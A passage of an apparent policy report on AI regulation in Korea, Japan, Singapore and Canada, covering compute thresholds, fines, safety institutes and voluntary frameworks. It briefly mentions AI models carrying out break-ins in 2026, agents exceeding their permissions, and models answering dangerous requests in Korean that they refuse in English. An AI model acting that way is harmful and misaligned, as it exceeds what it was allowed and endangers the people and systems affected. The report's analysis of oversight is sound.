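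Korea's procedures are also lighter. The act requires no inspection before launch and no third-party audit, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. A hospital supplier decides for itself whether its diagnostic tool is high-impact, and can ask the ministry if it is unsure. Certification is optional.

Jie finds that the two laws' transparency rules are largely aligned, though Korea's duties are narrower. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and must clearly label deepfakes that people could mistake for real recordings. For other generated content, they may use invisible labels in the file's metadata. People who use generative AI for private purposes have no duties.

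Korea's rules on transparency and high-impact AI came into force before those of the EU, whose law Korea supposedly copied. The transparency duties took effect more than six months before the EU's, which began on 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed its equivalent of the high-impact rules to December 2027, so Korean companies and officials will have to learn how such rules work without a European example to follow.

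### What departs from it?

Korea's threshold for frontier models is 10²⁶ operations of training compute, ten times the EU's. President Biden used the same figure in his October 2023 executive order on AI, and California also adopted it. The Korean ministry may have followed the Americans, or it may have wanted a number that no existing model had reached.

Foreign companies without an office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if they meet any one of three size tests: total revenue of 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, revenue of 10 billion won ($6.6 million) from AI services, or an average of one million Korean users a day over three months. A company already fined for ignoring a ministry order may also need one. The EU also requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, but it has no such size tests. Korea's tests closely follow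 those in its own data protection rules, so it appears to have taken this part from domestic law.

The two laws differ most in their penalties. Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?* gives three grounds for a fine: failing to appoint a representative, failing to tell users about generative AI, and disobeying an order to correct another violation. A developer that neglected its risk assessment under Article 32 would therefore receive an order first, and pay a fine only if it disobeyed. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine would be 0.003 percent of revenue. The EU could fine the same company 30 billion won, a thousand times as much, for breaking its rules on models.

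Korea's act has no list of banned uses. It also has no separate duties for general-purpose AI, which ECIPE's *Korea’s New AI Law* cites as evidence that the act does not derive from EU law.

Korea devoted much more of its act to supporting industry than the EU did. Judging by KLRI's table of contents, 17 articles concern technology and industry, and only six set out the duties of AI businesses. The 17 cover training data, data centres, start-ups, AI clusters and help for small companies.

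Direct evidence of borrowing is thin, and officials have mentioned foreign models only in general terms. The ministry said the draft decree took "international normative trends" into account, and Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, told reporters that Korea was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus". Neither remark identifies the EU as the source, and no drafting record has come to light showing which foreign texts the legislators used. Choi Kyoung-jin, who heads the Korean association for AI law, thinks the government may consult the EU's detailed criteria when it revises the provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI (이 and 남, 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*). Using those criteria would be clearer evidence of borrowing than anything from 2024.

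*한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) probably gives the best short description of the act, as a mixture of European-style law that protects rights and American-style law that promotes industry, with more weight on the latter. European influence is plausible for high-impact AI and transparency but weak for frontier models.

### Why did Korea want a statute?

Industrial policy was one reason. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), a press release issued when the act passed, put new institutions and support for industry ahead of rules for high-impact and generative AI. Korea wants its own frontier-scale models, trained domestically and in Korean, and the act gives the state a legal basis for helping the companies that build them. The safety duties have so far placed little burden on these companies because their models are below the threshold. Article 32 will also apply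 to any of them that builds a frontier model.

Korea's legal tradition also favoured a statute. Korean governments often organise a policy field around a basic act, which assigns responsibilities to ministries and can authorise spending. Once legislators had decided to promote AI through such an act, they could add duties for companies to the same bill. This may explain why a government that preferred promotion to regulation ended up with a binding law.

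There was also public pressure. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the chatbot iLuda, which its makers suspended in 2021 within two weeks of launch because of its abusive language, and a 2024 scandal over Telegram users who made sexually explicit images, mostly of underage girls. These cases help explain the labelling rules but have little to do with Article 32.

The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which Korea hosted with the UK, is a more likely influence on the frontier duties. Sixteen companies promised there to publish safety frameworks, and ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate through their safety institutes. Korea opened its own institute six months later and passed the act the following month. But the summit cannot explain the whole law. Members of the previous Assembly, whose term ended in May 2024, had already introduced 170 bills that mentioned AI, according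 to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

### The AI Safety Institute

The Korean AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024, before the National Assembly voted on the act that gave it a statutory basis. Its work resembles that of its British counterpart. The Korean institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, told 김 (2026) in the interview *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* that it had assessed models in the government's programme for domestic foundation models, helped with safety checks before the internet company Kakao and the Assembly deployed AI systems, and studied the safety of AI agents with a Singaporean institution.

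Kim gave a good reason to test a model in Korea even after a foreign institute has tested it. The same model can score differently on safety in Korean than in English. It might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Korean, and a British test would not necessarily reveal this.

But the institute has no guaranteed access to models before release. Kim said companies don't grant access just because the institute wants to test their models, and Korea would have to secure it through diplomacy and legislation. The institute also can't approve or stop a release. It gives evidence to companies and the government, which make the decision. So although Korea passed a binding law, its testers depend on developers' goodwill, much as Britain's do.

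Safety funding is also short. The government plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 but less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, according to ministry figures that a lawmaker obtained for *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). Kim has asked the government for an isolated facility where Korean companies could test AI systems without risk to outside networks.

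### Unclear duties and a preference for amendment

Companies have complained less about how strict the act is than about how hard it is to tell whether it applies to them. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI (조 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Some companies see little benefit in invisible watermarks, because ministry guidelines still require them to tell users in text or speech that AI made the content.

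The definition of an AI business is also disputed. CCIA (2025), an American technology industry group, complained that the term was too broad and asked the ministry to separate developers' duties from those of companies that build AI into their services. In 김 (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, the Korean lawyer Kang Ji-won worries that the definition may be too narrow. A bank that screens loan applications with a model it built itself might argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the act. Applicants might then never learn that AI was involved, and would have little chance to contest the result.

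The scope of "high-impact AI" is equally uncertain. In January 2026 the government said that the category covered fully automated systems and that no domestic service fell into it. Lee reads the ministry's guidelines more broadly. He argues that a system may still count as high-impact if a recruiter simply copies its ranking and signs off on it. 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026) reports that the ministry began revising its guideline in September, while the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls to slow AI development.

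Legislators introduced nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One, from the conservative legislator Kim Sung-won, would let the state designate models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. That would bring Korea closer to the EU, where the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. Another bill would require companies to set limits in advance on what AI agents may do.

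On 6 November 2026 the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which coordinates AI policy across the government, decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones. Legislators had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in the 29 months since the new Assembly opened, almost five times the previous monthly rate. Ha Jung-woo, the council's vice-chair, said he wanted companies to be able to predict the rules and citizens to feel safe (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*).

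The council allowed exceptions, letting ministries propose separate laws for defence and national security, which the act does not cover, and for fields such as AI data centres where speed matters to industry. Ministries should also legislate quickly if AI misuse endangers lives or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it. Otherwise, the council wants to clarify companies' existing duties before adding more.

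The decision guides ministries, but members of the Assembly can introduce any bill. If ministries follow the decision, Korea will probably import any further rules for frontier models as amendments to Article 32 or its decree. The government could lower the threshold or drop one of the three conditions by decree, but raising the fines would need a vote in the Assembly.

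## Why did Japan and Singapore choose guidance and testing over binding duties?

Japan considered a binding law for frontier developers in 2024, then passed a law without penalties in 2025. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and testing tools, and uses binding law mainly for particular harms such as election deepfakes. Both governments argued that guidance would protect the public without slowing the use of AI. Japan's government now thinks guidance is not enough for the most capable models, and in November 2026 it outlined a bill with duties and penalties.

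### How Japan arrived at a law without penalties

In early 2024 the Japanese government signalled a preference for strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act*. That February, lawyers and a scholar working with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) drafted a plan for a law on frontier models, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (殿村, 岡田, 生貝 and colleagues, 2024). The draft compared the EU's political agreement on the AI Act, President Biden's executive order and Chinese rules. Under its proposed system, the state would designate large developers, require them to test their models and report to the government, and penalise those that did not comply.

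The government then set up an expert panel, which reached a different conclusion. On 26 December 2024, the day Korea's National Assembly passed its AI act, the panel agreed on an interim report that warned against stifling innovation. The panel wanted to limit legal regulation to matters that companies could not be expected to handle voluntarily, according to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). Between the two documents, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 and American voters had re-elected Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's order. Either event could have made binding rules seem less urgent, but it is hard to show that either influenced the panel.

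Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June, and the rest on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office. The act puts the prime minister in charge of an AI Strategic Headquarters whose members are all the other ministers. The headquarters drafts a national Basic Plan for the cabinet to approve.

Under Article 7 of the act, a business that develops, provides or uses AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures, but it faces no penalty under the act if it refuses. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, and Article 16 requires it to study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). If a chatbot helped criminals defraud pensioners, for example, officials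 could investigate and advise the developer to add safeguards, but they could not use the act to order it to do so.

The act probably covers foreign developers too. Its text does not mention them, but discussions in the Diet indicated that it should apply to them, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

### The Basic Plan and the safety institute

Japan's cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan in December 2025. The plan promotes the use and development of AI alongside measures to make it trustworthy, and it commits the government to expanding the Japan AI Safety Institute. The government founded the institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. The institute first published guides on evaluating AI systems and attacking them in tests. Haggard and McKinney report that it now evaluates frontier models.

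Japan's government released a draft revision of the plan in June 2026, about six months after adopting it. Ministers were concerned about cyberattacks that use models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and they proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. They could revise the plan quickly because it needs only a cabinet decision, but it commits the government without imposing any duties on Anthropic.

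### Can guidance compel a company?

Companies get most of their detailed instructions from ministries. The main document is the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024. A group of experts has been revising its section on risks since August 2026, but officials have not released their briefing papers for any of the group's three meetings (日本時事新聞, *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開*, 2026). In August the government also drafted principles on intellectual property, which ask companies to disclose how they collect training data. The principles are not legally binding (Japan Today, *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*), but they cover overseas companies that offer AI services in Japan (The Japan Times, *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data*, 2026).

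Government purchasing can turn such advice into an obligation. The expert panel's summary of its interim report, *中間とりまとめ 概要* (2025), recommended proper AI procurement. The Digital Agency, which oversees government computing, issued a guideline on buying and using generative AI in May 2025, and a 2026 edition now applies. Under the 2025 edition, each ministry was to appoint a chief AI officer, and officials received checklists for tenders and contracts.

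A ministry that wants a chatbot to answer questions about pensions could require bidders to show how they tested it for false answers and how they would report a failure. A company that ignored the guidance would lose the bid. The winner's promises would be in its contract, so the ministry could end the contract or claim damages if the company broke them. Private companies can have a similar effect by copying the government's checklist into their own contracts.

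The evidence that this happens is fairly weak. No tender records have come to light in which officials rejected a bidder for failing a safety requirement, and no developer is known to have changed its model to win a contract. The winning bidder may also be a Japanese integrator that builds on an American model. In that case, the contract binds the integrator, and the developer might never see the checklist.

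There is also evidence that guidance does not compel every company. Some refused to cooperate with government surveys under Article 16, according to a November 2026 working-group paper described in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The paper does not identify the companies or the surveys. Guidance probably works best on companies that sell to the state or deal with the same officials year after year. A foreign developer with millions of Japanese subscribers and few government contracts has less to lose by refusing.

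### The Hiroshima Process

Japan has also helped to write rules for other countries. It used its 2023 presidency of the G7 to start the Hiroshima AI Process. By the end of that October, the G7 governments had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code lists eleven voluntary actions for developers, including identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life, reporting publicly on its abilities and limits, sharing information about incidents and protecting models against theft.

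Since February 2025, developers have been able to use an OECD questionnaire to report how they follow the code. The OECD publishes the answers, but no one audits them. If a company described a thorough testing programme, readers would have no way to tell whether it had skipped any tests.

It is fair to call this an export, with some qualifications. About 50 countries joined a "Friends Group" that Japan launched in 2024 to support the process, but members do not have to change their laws. The code also resembles the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven American companies in July 2023, so Japan was partly spreading American ideas.

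Japan's expert panel recommended that the government's guidelines follow the Hiroshima Process, and Article 13 refers to international norms in general. Japan therefore imports standards that it helped to negotiate, and its companies can use the same practices at home and in other G7 countries. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary has proposed that a Hiroshima report also count towards any reporting duty in Japanese law.

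### Singapore's frameworks

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both promotes and regulates the digital industry, has written voluntary frameworks for each new kind of AI. It began in 2019 with a framework for traditional AI, such as systems that score loan applications.

The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI followed in May 2024. IMDA wrote it with the AI Verify Foundation, a body it had set up to bring companies into its testing work. Its nine parts include accountability, data, incident reporting, independent testing and security. The framework recommends that developers publish standard information about their models, much as food companies label their products. It also suggests that each party should be responsible for what it controls. For example, a developer should answer for how it trained a model, while a hospital that connects the model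 to patient records should answer for who can see them.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, launched the framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026, the day Korea's act took effect. The framework covers AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four dimensions: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

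A travel company that lets an agent book flights could apply all four. It might give the agent one payment card with a low limit and require an employee to approve any nonrefundable booking. Engineers would test the agent with misleading web pages and log what it did. The company would tell customers what the agent could buy for them and how to stop it.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework applies to organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, whether they build the agents or buy them. Most of its advice therefore concerns how a business uses a model, and the model's developer could be in another country.

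### What does AI Verify save a company?

IMDA launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, as a pilot in 2022 and released the code publicly in 2023. A company runs the tests on its own computers, so it doesn't have to give the government its model or data. The toolkit combines technical tests, such as whether a model treats groups of people differently, with questions about how the company manages the system. IMDA later added tools for language models. AI Verify produces a report but does not give a pass mark or government approval.

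In October 2023 IMDA and the American standards agency NIST published a mapping, or crosswalk, between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. IMDA later mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

Fairness is a simple example of how a mapping helps. A software company in Singapore sells a loan-screening model and tests it with AI Verify. It finds that the model rejects 6 percent of creditworthy men and 9 percent of creditworthy women. The company records the three-percentage-point gap, explains why it chose this fairness metric and decides what to change. An American bank then asks whether the company follows the NIST framework. Measure 2.11 of that framework covers evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. The company can reuse its AI Verify test and records to answer the bank.

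Without a mapping, an employee would have to compare the two frameworks line by line, and the company might run a second test to be safe. The mapping saves more work with each item that matches and each customer who asks, and it would save even more for a small company without a compliance department.

But even with the mapping, the bank could reject the model, because neither framework limits the gap between men and women. The company would also have to do anything that NIST recommends and AI Verify leaves out. If a customer wanted certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the company would still need an outside auditor, though its AI Verify records could shorten the audit. And because the NIST framework is voluntary, following it does not fulfill a frontier developer's duties under the EU act or California's SB 53. The mappings mainly help businesses that build products with AI.

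### Where Singapore does use binding law

Singapore has no general AI act, but several of its laws reach AI:

- The Personal Data Protection Act 2012 covers personal data that companies use to train or run AI systems. The maximum fine is S$1 million or 10 percent of a company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.
- A 2024 amendment to election law bans realistic fabricated content that shows candidates saying or doing things they did not say or do. It applies during election periods.
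- The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which Parliament passed in November 2025, provides for a commission that can act on online harms, including fabricated intimate images.
- Companies that sell AI software for diagnosing patients need to comply with medical device law.

These laws regulate data, content or a product, and none requires the developer of a general-purpose model to assess whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a power company. Schwab and colleagues found the same pattern across their twenty jurisdictions, where prohibitions concern what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Under prohibitions on use, regulators have to wait until someone causes harm before they can enforce the law.

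Singapore's financial guidelines fall somewhere between law and advice. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions. The authority cannot fine a bank simply for departing from such guidelines, but it can consider the departure when it judges how well the bank manages risk. This gives banks a strong reason to comply, through a mechanism that is explicit here but not in the evidence on Japanese purchasing.

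### Do the governments' reasons hold up?

Japan's Cabinet Office said the country needed a new law because it was "lagging behind" in developing and using AI and many citizens were worried about the technology. The first problem is a reason to avoid costly rules, while the second could justify stricter ones, since worried people may not use AI. Singapore similarly describes its approach as guardrails that leave room for innovation, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

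Binding duties probably would not have driven frontier developers away. OpenAI opened an office in Tokyo in 2024, before Japan had an AI law, which fits the Japanese government's argument. But it launched a Korean subsidiary in September 2025, months after Korea enacted its law, and Anthropic announced an office in Seoul the next month. This suggests that developers are willing to open offices in a country with modest binding duties if they want its customers. Korea's fines are tiny, however, so the comparison cannot show what a stricter law would do.

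Speed is a better argument for guidance. Singapore produced guidance on AI agents while most governments were still working out what to do about chatbots. The EU took more than five years to get from a proposal to enforceable duties for frontier models. But a narrow bill need not take that long to draft. Japan's working group on new duties first met on 28 October 2026, and the government had an outline a month later. Guidance may be most useful for technical details that change every few months, but a statute can leave those to a ministry anyway.

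Singapore's small market gives it a reason to be careful about binding duties, since a developer would lose little revenue by withdrawing a model there. Google stopped accepting political advertising in Singapore in 2019 after the government introduced new rules for it. Yet Singapore has kept passing binding laws for online platforms and the large companies have stayed, so it can evidently regulate foreign technology companies when it thinks the harm is serious. The market-size argument does not apply to Japan, which has more than 120 million people.

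Dependence on trade explains the mappings to foreign standards well, but it doesn't fully explain why Singapore's frameworks are voluntary. Singapore's trade is worth more than three times its annual output, and its companies need to satisfy American, European and Asian customers. Mapping one set of tests to several standards lowers those companies' costs. However, Singapore could have written a binding law and mapped that to foreign standards too.

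Singapore's reluctance to choose between blocs may help explain its preference for voluntary frameworks. Its wider policy is to work with both Washington and Beijing, and in 2025 it hosted a meeting at which researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere agreed on priorities for AI safety research. Adopting the EU act wholesale might have looked like joining a European camp, and voluntary frameworks avoid that. This explanation is inferred from Singapore's foreign policy, and a binding law written in Singapore would not necessarily have meant taking sides. Japan is an American ally and a G7 member, so its preference for interoperability has more to do with companies' costs than with neutrality.

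### Are developers left unbound?

Critics argue that voluntary rules work only on companies that already want to behave well. A developer that skips testing saves money and can release its model sooner, and the government may not find out because it cannot demand the evidence. Schwab and colleagues conclude that where middle powers deal with models at all, they build the capacity to observe them instead of placing duties on developers.

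Anthropic, a frontier developer, agrees with part of this criticism. Its Japanese subsidiary told the government's working group on 11 November 2026 that voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient. It supported clear rules and government oversight for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google urged the group to avoid rigid rules and duties that apply before release. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops Japanese language models, was more concerned about competition. It warned that if the rules did not reach foreign providers, the burden would fall on companies that take precautions in Japan. Anthropic may benefit from rules that match what it already does, and Google may benefit from avoiding such rules.

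Japan and Singapore can reasonably argue that voluntary AI rules do not leave companies free to do as they like, because existing laws still apply to fraud, unsafe products and misuse of data. They can also argue that officials learn more from companies that cooperate than from companies that answer every question through lawyers. Voluntary practices may also become more binding over time. Schwab and colleagues cite an account of "convergence through practice", in which shared tests and customers' expectations come to function like regulation.

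This reply is convincing for a bank or hospital that uses AI, because a regulator already supervises it and its customers can ask for an AI Verify report. It is weaker for a frontier developer. If a model helped criminals attack a hospital, Japanese or Singaporean prosecutors could pursue the criminals, but there might be no law that required the developer to test for the danger. The refusals under Article 16 also show that cooperation sometimes fails, and it may fail when the government most needs the information.

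### Did the incidents of 2026 change either country's mind?

Japan has moved towards binding duties. Its working group wrote that concern had grown since the start of 2026 about AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unexpected behaviour by AI systems. Those concerns cover events such as the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models, though the government does not appear to have tied the bill to any one incident. The government was already worried about Claude Mythos before the break-ins became public, as its June revision of the Basic Plan shows.

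Officials also studied foreign rules. A paper for the working group's second meeting compared the EU act's compute threshold and fines with those in American state laws. The group then cited the EU and California as places that already impose duties on developers. This is more direct evidence of foreign influence than there is for Korea's act, although Japan has not yet chosen its own threshold.

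On 18 November the working group proposed a narrow law, which 日本時事新聞 describes. Providers of highly capable AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm, and the government could demand information, make recommendations and issue orders. The law would also give the AI Safety Institute a larger role. It would cover foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan but exempt specialised systems that carry little risk. The group was wary of placing the same duties on companies that merely build someone else's model into their products.

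The group still thought it wrong to regulate the development and use of AI as such, so it recommended "indirect" penalties. A provider that neglected its safety measures would be punished only if it also defied the government's demands, for example by refusing to report. Similarly, a developer in Korea normally pays a fine only after disobeying an order.

*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the government's AI strategy panel outlined the draft bill on 27 November, which would require advanced AI providers to take measures against cyberattacks. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister who spoke at that day's working-group meeting, had helped run the LDP's AI project team when its advisers drafted a plan for binding rules in 2024. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up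 to a year and on-site inspections. Jiji gives no such figures, so they may change or prove wrong. A fine of that size would be about thirty times Korea's maximum but far below the EU's.

Faisal expects the government to submit the bill to the Diet session that begins in early 2027. Until the Diet passes it, the 2025 act remains in force without penalties. The government also plans to review more than 16,000 laws and regulations to make AI easier to use, according to Ziegler's *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026). Ministers evidently think they can impose a few duties on the most capable models while promoting AI almost everywhere else.

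There is no known comparable bill in Singapore. Singapore's government published its agentic framework, which covers agents that exceed their permissions, months before the summer's break-ins, so the framework was not a response to them. A Singaporean company can follow it to limit what its own agents do, but cannot make an American laboratory secure the environment in which it tests a new model.

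## Why did Canada give up its comprehensive AI bill, and what replaced it?

Canada has moved in the opposite direction from Japan. Its government proposed a binding AI law for the whole private sector in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the bill died in January 2025 without a final vote. Since then the government has chosen a national strategy, a larger safety institute and bills against particular harms. No Canadian law in force requires frontier developers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

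### What would the bill have required?

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was one of three parts of Bill C-27. The others were a new privacy law and a tribunal to hear privacy appeals. AIDA's main duties concerned "high-impact" systems, the label that Korea later used. A company responsible for such a system would have had to:

- identify, assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased results;
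- monitor whether its precautions worked, and keep records;
- publish a plain-language description of the system;
- notify the minister if use of the system caused material harm or was likely to.

The minister could have ordered an independent audit, or told a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Breaking these rules could have brought a fine of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. For the worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, the maximum rose to C$25 million or 5 percent, and individuals could have gone to prison.

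The bill's 2022 text did not define which systems were high-impact. The cabinet would have decided that later by regulation, and officials expected the first regulations about two years after the bill passed. A bank could not tell from the bill whether the new duties would apply to its loan-screening model.

The bill also defined harm as injury or loss to an individual. Like the OECD's definition of a serious incident, this might have left out a break-in by an AI agent that hurt nobody. AIDA exempted federal departments, so it would not have covered a system the government used to sort visa applications.

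### How the 2023 amendments followed the EU

In autumn 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent amendments to the House of Commons industry committee. One of his stated aims was to align the bill with the EU's AI Act. He proposed seven high-impact areas: employment, access to services, biometrics, online content moderation and ranking, health care, courts and policing. Most match entries on the EU's high-risk list. Content moderation is the main exception, because the EU regulates it through a separate law.

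ChatGPT had exposed another gap, because a general-purpose system has no single use to put on such a list. Champagne therefore proposed separate duties for these systems. Before release, a developer would have had to assess the risks of foreseeable uses, test whether its precautions worked and publicly describe the system's limits. It would also have had to try to make AI-generated content identifiable. The amendments set no compute threshold.

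David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, describes AIDA as "edging more towards the European model" in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (November 2026). He is well placed to know, because he was justice minister when the government introduced the bill. However, he now speaks for a government that has abandoned it.

The evidence of European influence is stronger here than for Korea's act, because Champagne, the responsible minister, named the EU law. But EU negotiators did not agree on a text until December 2023, so he was aligning his bill with a draft and could not have learned from the law's results.

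### Who opposed it?

Civil society groups and academics complained that the government had written the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) without consulting the public. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, blames years of controversy partly on a consultation that industry dominated and that excluded workers and civil society. Critics also disliked the enforcement plan because the new AI commissioner would have been an official in the industry minister's department, which promotes Canadian AI companies. Dozens of groups and experts asked the government to withdraw the bill and start again.

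Technology companies had different objections. Representatives of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft told the committee in February 2024 that the high-impact categories were so broad that they would cover low-risk uses. Champagne's list had partly answered the complaint about vagueness, but it also gave companies specific duties to oppose.

The bill also had prominent supporters. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal researcher who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, urged Parliament to pass it quickly and wanted tougher rules for the most capable systems. But satisfying both sets of critics would have been hard. An independent regulator with wider powers might have won over the civil society groups but made the companies more hostile.

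### Did the calendar kill it, or a loss of support?

The committee began voting on C-27 clause by clause in April 2024. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government had no majority. Members argued for months over the privacy provisions, which came first, and never reached AIDA. From late September, a dispute over government documents blocked most business in the House. On 6 January 2025, Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and every unfinished government bill, including C-27.

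After prorogation, the House can vote to restore a bill in the next session at the stage it had reached. But Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election before the House returned, which removed that option.

The parliamentary calendar explains why AIDA died when it did, but not why the new government has not reintroduced it. Within months, the government reintroduced the text of a cybersecurity bill that had died with AIDA. In June 2026 it also introduced a new privacy bill, C-36, with the same two levels of maximum fines as the privacy part of C-27. The Liberals now have a majority, so they could pass AIDA without opposition votes.

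Evan Solomon, whom Carney made Canada's first AI minister, gave some of the reasons in June 2025. He said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", and that the United States and China had no wish to accept constraints. The second remark suggests that competition influenced the decision. There is less evidence of coercion. Canada withdrew its digital services tax that month under American pressure, but Washington is not known to have made any public threat over AIDA.

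It is harder to judge how much support the bill had lost before January 2025. The government never withdrew it, but left AIDA pending for two and a half years in the same bill as a contested privacy law, when it could have moved the AI rules separately.

### A voluntary code and a safety institute

Champagne launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, as a stopgap until AIDA took effect. Signatories promise to assess risks, test their systems and publish information about what the systems can and cannot do. Developers of systems open to the public also promise to use outside auditors before release. Early signatories included Cohere, BlackBerry and the telecoms company Telus. Tobi Lütke, who heads Shopify, one of Canada's largest technology companies, refused to support the code and said the country needed more builders, not "more referees".

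Developers who sign the code commit to keeping a database of incidents reported after release. The code includes no commitment to send the database to the government, and no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. The code was meant as a stopgap until AIDA became law, but now that AIDA is gone, no law is due to replace the code.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years. It pays for academic research and for projects that the government directs through the National Research Council. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the government promised C$50 million to expand the institute so that it can track new risks, do technical research and evaluate models openly. Schwab and colleagues give a newer name for the institute, but the strategy still uses the old one. Like its counterparts in Britain and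 Korea, the institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model.

### What is in the 2026 strategy?

The government published the strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie says it helps fill the gap the failed bill left. Solomon's department had received more than 11,000 submissions, which partly addressed the complaint that AIDA's drafters had not consulted the public.

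The strategy's case for safety is largely economic. Only 12 percent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the government wants 60 percent to use it by 2034. It thinks distrust is one of the main obstacles. Canada came 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI in a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, and half of Canadians consider AI a threat to humanity. Rules that reassure the public should therefore speed up adoption. This reasoning favours visible protections, such as labels on AI-generated content and the planned "Canada Trusted AI" certificate, but gives the government less reason to regulate dangers that most customers never see, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

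The Council on Foreign Relations divides the new approach into three tracks: domestic capacity, laws against specific harms, and coalitions on particular issues.

**Domestic capacity** gets most of the attention. Lametti says Canada does not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border", meaning the American companies that run the largest data centres. The strategy includes a public supercomputer and C$700 million to give smaller companies affordable computing power. It also describes partnerships for large data centres, with a proposed 850 megawatts by 2030 that could later grow to 2.3 gigawatts. Canadian companies may need 5.5 gigawatts for AI by 2030, so the first stage would cover about 15 percent of that. American companies are still building in Canada on a scale the government can't match. Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, while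 the federal government has committed C$2 billion to computing.

This spending makes it harder for a foreign government or company to cut Canadians off from AI services, but it does little to make an American model safer. A hospital that ran an open-weight model on a Canadian server would control its patients' data, but the model would have the same flaws as on a server in Virginia.

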